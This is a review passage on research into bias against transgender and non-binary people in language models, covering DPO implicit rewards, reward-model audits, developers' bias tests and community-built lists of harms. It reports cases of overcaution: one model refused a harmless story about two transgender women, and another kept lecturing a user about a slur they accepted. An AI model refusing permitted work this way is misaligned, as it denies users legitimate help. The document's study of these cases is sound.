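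Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a much larger failure when only the wording changed. They trained both kinds of reward on a few handwritten responses, rewarding those that agreed with a statement over those that disagreed. Both learned to rank these responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had led the implicit rewards to rank the paraphrases in the wrong order.

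The cause is how each reward is calculated. A separate reward model scores the language model's internal representation of the whole response, which captures much of the response's meaning. An implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of the particular words, so raising it for one sentence can lower it for another with the same meaning. When Razin and colleagues changed the subject matter instead, for example from general chat to mathematics, implicit rewards did at least as well as separate reward models.

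The two sentences in a WinoQueer pair differ only in the identity word, so the test relies on the kind of surface detail to which implicit rewards are most sensitive. Rephrasing the sentences might change a selection rate considerably, and Ovalle and colleagues' result would be stronger if it held across different wordings. This is mainly a problem if the implicit reward is taken as a measure of what people prefer, since by definition it accurately measures how DPO changed the probability of these exact sentences.

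### Audits of separately trained reward models

Ovalle and colleagues trained no reward model, so their results can't show whether the reward models used in RLHF favour stigmatising statements. Other researchers have audited such models, though mostly for bias against other groups.

Christian and colleagues had ten public reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. The models systematically marked down references to some groups, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training for harmlessness, perhaps because such words often appear in responses that annotators reject. If a reward model also marked down TGNB terms, it would score the TGNB sentence in a WinoQueer pair lower, the reverse of what Ovalle and colleagues found for implicit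 rewards.

Kumar, He and colleagues found in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) that mentioning identity can also raise the score. They trained reward models on SHP and HH-RLHF, two of the three datasets used to train the models that Ovalle and colleagues tested. They gave each reward model two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man".

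In a Llama 2 7B reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit, the woman's copy beat the man's 90% of the time. Kumar and colleagues also included a copy with no statement of identity, which lost to the woman's copy 99% of the time and to the man's 93%. If they had compared only the woman's copy with the plain one, they might have reported an overwhelming bias towards women, when much of the effect came from including any statement of identity. The WinoQueer experiment has no control for this effect.

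The bias was strong enough to affect judgements of quality. The reward model normally agreed with human preferences 79% of the time, but agreement fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse answer began with "I am a woman". Kumar and colleagues found similar biases in seven model architectures and reduced them by adding altered examples to the training data.

The paper's central idea is that aligned models inherit bias from the models they are built on. Work on reward models supports this better than the paper's own correlations do. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma, Google's family of open models, and finds systematic differences in the values they reward. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of preference data.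 They also appeared in the probabilities of the underlying language models. The study concerns broad values, so it doesn't establish that bias against TGNB people is inherited in the same way.

None of this work shows that biased preferences cause a biased language model. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Constitutions to Control* by adding bias to the preference labels. Their models recommended one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers flipped a growing share of the labels to favour the stereotypical choice, trained reward models on them, and fine-tuned language models on the responses those reward models scored highest.

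With ordinary reward models, the more bias Gaebler and colleagues added, the more often the finished model made stereotypical recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the fine-tuning. The language models learned only by imitating the selected responses, a form of SFT. This makes it more plausible that biased preferences could have caused the rise in Llama 13B's regard gap, most of which came from SFT on preferred responses.

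Gaebler and colleagues largely prevented the bias by using a different reward, a weighted sum of scores on separate written criteria. One criterion penalises treating similar people differently, but none records which group benefits, so the reward can pick up little stereotyping from the labels. With this reward, stereotypical recommendations barely rose as the researchers added more bias.

Kumar and colleagues tested statements of race as well as gender, but their gender comparison, like that of Gaebler and colleagues, covered only women and men. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, came closer to covering TGNB people by testing seven reward models on BBQ, a set of questions designed to elicit stereotypical answers. Two of the seven tended to score the stereotypical answer highest, while two built on Pythia tended to favour answers such as "unknown". BBQ's gender questions include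 some about transgender men and women, but Elle does not discuss those results separately.

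## Are developers' bias tests too narrow, and what should replace them?

In 2024, most leading chatbots came with no public test of bias against any social group, and the tests developers did use contained few questions about TGNB people. Ovalle and colleagues recommend tests built with the people affected. Newer studies, some built this way, have found problems that comparing men with women would miss, such as refusals to write harmless stories and skewed choices about medical appointments.

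### What developers tested in 2024

Ovalle and colleagues read the public documents for the top 15 entries on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Three entries (Reka Core, GLM-4 and Zephyr-ORPO) had no documented bias testing. The most common method, used for nine entries, was red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Commercial developers tended to keep the details private.

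Some documents named only TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats falsehoods, or RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether neutral openings lead to toxic text. Neither measures bias against particular groups. Not counting these two tests, only five entries had a public test of group bias: Gemini Advanced, Mixtral and three generations of Claude.

| Test | What it looks for | TGNB people covered | Entries that used it |
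|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGender, WinoBias | Links between occupations and men or women | None | Gemini Advanced |
| BOLD | Bias in free writing | None | Mixtral |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal decisions in hypothetical cases | "Non-binary" | Three Claude models |
| BBQ | Stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions | Transgender men and women | All five |

All five used BBQ, so every entry with a public test of group bias had some questions about transgender people. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, counted only 864 among BBQ's 5,672 questions on gender. Ovalle and colleagues add that BBQ's original paper does not mention these questions, so a developer could publish a gender score without realising that it covered transgender people.

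In 2024, ten of the fifteen entries had no public test of bias against any group, which was a bigger gap than narrow tests. The fifteen entries are not independent, since several developers appear more than once.

Ovalle and colleagues write that their own tests found harms that popular benchmarks miss. This is clearly right for WinoGender, WinoBias and BOLD, which leave out TGNB people. It is only a guess for BBQ, because they used TANGO and WinoQueer in their experiments and did not compare them with BBQ on the same models.

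Among the models surveyed, only the Claude models had a documented bias test on preference data. The test used a set of preferences held back from training.

### Bias tests in 2026

Developers now report most of their safety testing in system cards, long documents they publish with each model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model performed about as well as earlier ones on prompts about "bias and integrity". Its card for Mythos 5.1 lists the same category among its standard evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the 5.2 card in November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. That card still has a section on safeguards and harmlessness, the heading under which Anthropic previously summarised these results. Readers can't tell from the category's name which groups the prompts cover.

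OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on health, hallucinations, alignment and monitoring a model's reasoning. None of the headings in its first nine sections mentions bias or fairness, though a bias test could appear under a broader heading such as "Model Safety".

"Bias" in these documents can also mean political or ideological slant. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 for such slant on 500 prompts, aiming to make ChatGPT "objective by default". A model could do well on that test and still treat some groups worse than others. So when a developer says it tests for bias, that is weak evidence that it tests for bias against TGNB people.

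### What Ovalle and colleagues recommend

Ovalle and colleagues warn against uncritically adding TGNB identities to the bias tests that developers already use, because each test reflects a particular social hierarchy. WinoBias, for example, relies on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. There is no comparable stereotype about non-binary people's jobs, so if a developer put "non-binary person" into the same sentences, the score would be hard to interpret. Ovalle and colleagues make a similar criticism of Discrim-Eval, which includes non-binary people but uses hypothetical scenarios instead of documented harms.

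They would prefer developers to build tests with the communities concerned, starting from harms that people have experienced. WinoQueer, which drew on a survey of LGBTQ+ people, is an example. But a general-purpose chatbot has too many uses for any community to anticipate. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) responds by specifying processes instead of fair outcomes, with separate obligations for the company that provides a model and the organisation that deploys it. Under this approach, a hospital that uses a chatbot to book appointments would have its own duties, and it is better placed than the developer to know what could go wrong there.

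Ovalle and colleagues also want standard checks of the reward signals used in alignment, so that developers can catch a bias before further training reinforces it. They mention RewardBench and M-RewardBench, two test suites for reward models, as starting points, and offer their own method for DPO models. That method would need neutral and favourable comparison sentences before it could serve as a standard.

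Finally, Ovalle and colleagues recommend open access to the reference model, the preference data, the reward model and the details of the fine-tuning. They could compare base, SFT and DPO models only because Contextual AI had released a model from each stage. Developers also need good documentation. For example, a developer who reuses HH-RLHF's examples of refusal for SFT needs to know what a proper refusal looks like and at which stage to teach it. Ovalle and colleagues also want dataset makers to disclose the annotators' backgrounds and explain how they chose the data.

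Commercial developers have an obvious reason to resist releasing a reference model, since it accounts for much of the cost of the finished product. A cheaper step would be to publish bias scores for the base, SFT and final models without releasing the first two. Outsiders couldn't check the figures, but they could see at which stage a bias grew.

### A list of harms made with TGNB people

A Google team has since built much of what the first of these recommendations calls for. In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) made an initial list of harms by probing models and reading real users' prompts. They then surveyed 120 TGNB people in the United States and held five workshops with 20 experts from the community. Each workshop produced a classification of harms, and the researchers merged the five.

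More than half of the harmful behaviours in the final list concern how models portray TGNB people. Others include giving unsafe medical advice and using a person's former name, which can reveal to an employer that the person is transgender. The experts gave high priority to including non-white and non-Western TGNB people, contradicting harmful input, and preventing both misinformation and the use of TGNB identities as a political weapon.

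Some of the behaviours probably result from attempts to make models safe. When the researchers asked for a story about two transgender women, one model refused on the grounds that it should not write anything sexually suggestive. In a logged conversation, a user who had been taking oestrogen for six months said they didn't mind a particular slur, but the model kept reminding them that it was derogatory. A toxicity classifier would not flag either response.

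Ungless and colleagues also separate responses that are harmful in themselves, such as hate speech, from patterns that are harmful only across many responses. A single story with a thin transgender character is unobjectionable, but a model that almost never writes fat transgender characters leaves people out. The stories of rejection and hardship in the TANGO experiment are a pattern of this second kind. Workshop participants complained about this pattern, and one wanted "nice cute stories where trans folks aren't dying". In the survey, 59 of 104 respondents said that a character's transition should be the explicit focus of less than half of creative content about TGNB people, and only five said more than half.

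To try out the list, the researchers gave five models 972 creative-writing prompts covering 36 identities, and had Gemini Pro judge the results. ChatGPT, Olmo and both Gemini models, but not Claude Sonnet, were more likely to dwell on negative experiences of gender when the character was TGNB. ChatGPT was the only model significantly more likely to refuse prompts about transgender people than prompts about others. No model focused on transition in more than 20% of its responses about transgender people.

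Ungless and colleagues call this a "toy example", and it covers only seven of the harmful behaviours. Human annotators checked about 2% of Gemini Pro's labels. Gemini Pro's F1 score on negative experiences was between 0.75 and 0.88. It was also one of the five models under test, so small differences between them may not mean much.

### Models that deny bias but show it in their choices

A developer could also ask a model directly whether it would treat transgender people equally, but Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* that the answer reveals very little. They tested seven models, all well behind the current generation: two versions each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Grok 3, plus Llama 3 70B. None showed bias when asked directly.

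The researchers then gave the models lists of ten words, five positive and five negative, and asked them to label each word "transgender" or "cisgender". The words came from a list of prejudices the team had drawn up in consultation with transgender people. The bias score is the share of "transgender" words that are negative, plus the share of "cisgender" words that are positive, minus one. For example, if a model labeled five words "transgender", four of them negative, and five words "cisgender", four of them positive, the score would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum bias against transgender people.

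Scores were above zero in most cases, in both English and Spanish, and the bias was consistent for words about appearance, risk and veracity. The result for risk could reflect the higher rate of violence that transgender people face, rather than hostility toward them. The result for veracity is harder to explain away, because it matches the old accusation that transgender people are deceiving others.

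In a second experiment, Hirsch and colleagues had the models act as schedulers and give a single medical appointment to one of two fictitious patients, one cisgender and one transgender. The researchers described each patient by name, age, sex assigned at birth and gender identity, and showed each of the 100 pairs in both orders. The GPT and Gemini models favoured the transgender patient for mental health care and for tests for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, while most models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology and breast care.

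Asking for an explanation reduced some of the differences in gynaecology and prostate care, but in mental health it increased the preference for transgender patients. Some of the explanations were medically wrong. For example, Llama 3 70B did not select a transgender patient for a transvaginal ultrasound, on the assumption that gender-affirming care had removed the need for one. When the researchers gave both patients equally urgent symptoms, the differences shrank but did not disappear.

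The models had to choose one patient every time, so a slight preference could produce a lopsided result. They may also have relied on how common a condition is in each group. That would be a poor way to choose between two individuals, and it could leave trans men waiting longer for gynaecological care that they need as much as cisgender women do. The experiment suggests that Ovalle and colleagues are too critical of hypothetical scenarios, which can reveal a good deal if their designers know which decisions matter to the people concerned.

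### Reducing bias between men and women does not help everyone equally

Narrow tests would matter less if training against bias between men and women also removed bias against everyone else. Paraschou and colleagues took three models that had already been through alignment (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and used DPO to train them on BBQ questions about men and women. They then tested the models on the rest of BBQ, with the transgender questions as a separate category.

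Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous. For example, a model might be told about a male and a female teacher, but not how good either is, and then be asked which is the good one. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. On ambiguous questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell in all three models, by 11 percentage points in Mistral, 14 in Llama and 2 in Qwen. In Llama it also fell by about 6 points for sexual orientation and 4 for disability. This means the models guessed more often, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the guesses followed stereotypes. Paraschou and colleagues nevertheless describe the change as a spillover of bias.

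The results for transgender people were better. Accuracy on both kinds of question combined rose in all three models, but by less than accuracy on questions about men and women that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Model | Men and women: before → after | Transgender people: before → after | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.68% → 94.34% | 72.82% → 86.50% | 0.86 | 7.84 |
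| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.46% → 93.65% | 72.22% → 83.67% | 6.24 | 9.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.07% → 98.44% | 83.33% → 85.30% | 10.74 | 13.14 |

On ambiguous questions alone, Llama improved by 20 points for men and women and by 4 points for transgender people, a gain that could be chance. Some of this difference is expected, because the test questions about men and women closely resembled the training questions. A single gender score would still mislead a developer who trained a model this way. With BBQ's mix of questions, Llama's combined score after training would be about 92%, even though its score for transgender people was 84%.

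### Disagreement about measures and aims

Broader tests can still be unsound. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of measuring misgendering: calculating which pronoun a model assigns the highest probability, and checking the pronouns in the text it generates. They conflicted in about a fifth of cases, so a developer could get a better result by switching methods without changing the model.

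Consulting a community also does not always produce one answer. Ungless and colleagues found that TGNB respondents differed widely on how a model should handle slurs. All their participants answered for a US, English-language setting, and a list made in India or Brazil might look quite different.

Some people reject the aim itself. They argue that if being a man or a woman is purely a matter of biological sex, it is false to call a trans woman "she", and a developer who trains a model to do so imposes a contested view on every user. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applied similar reasoning to federal purchasing. It directed agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and named "transgenderism" among the concepts it opposed. One of its examples was a model's answer that a user should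 not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Supporters of affirming language reply that a model has no neutral option, because calling a trans woman "he" also takes a side. They add that a person may lose a job or be in danger if a model reveals that they are transgender. One of the survey's respondents argued that presenting anti-trans views as reasonable "implicitly supports these stances". When Ungless and colleagues asked how models should handle polarising topics such as access to bathrooms, the most common answer was to present both sides but endorse the pro-TGNB one. A model that did so would not be neutral in the sense the order requires.

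This dispute matters much more for some tests than for others. A misgendering test assumes that a person's stated pronouns are the correct ones, so someone who rejects that assumption has reason to reject the score. The appointment test doesn't depend on that assumption, because a person who thinks that only biological sex counts should be especially keen for trans men to get gynaecological care. People can also object to a model that portrays transgender people as predators, or refuses to write a harmless story about them, without holding any particular view of what gender is.
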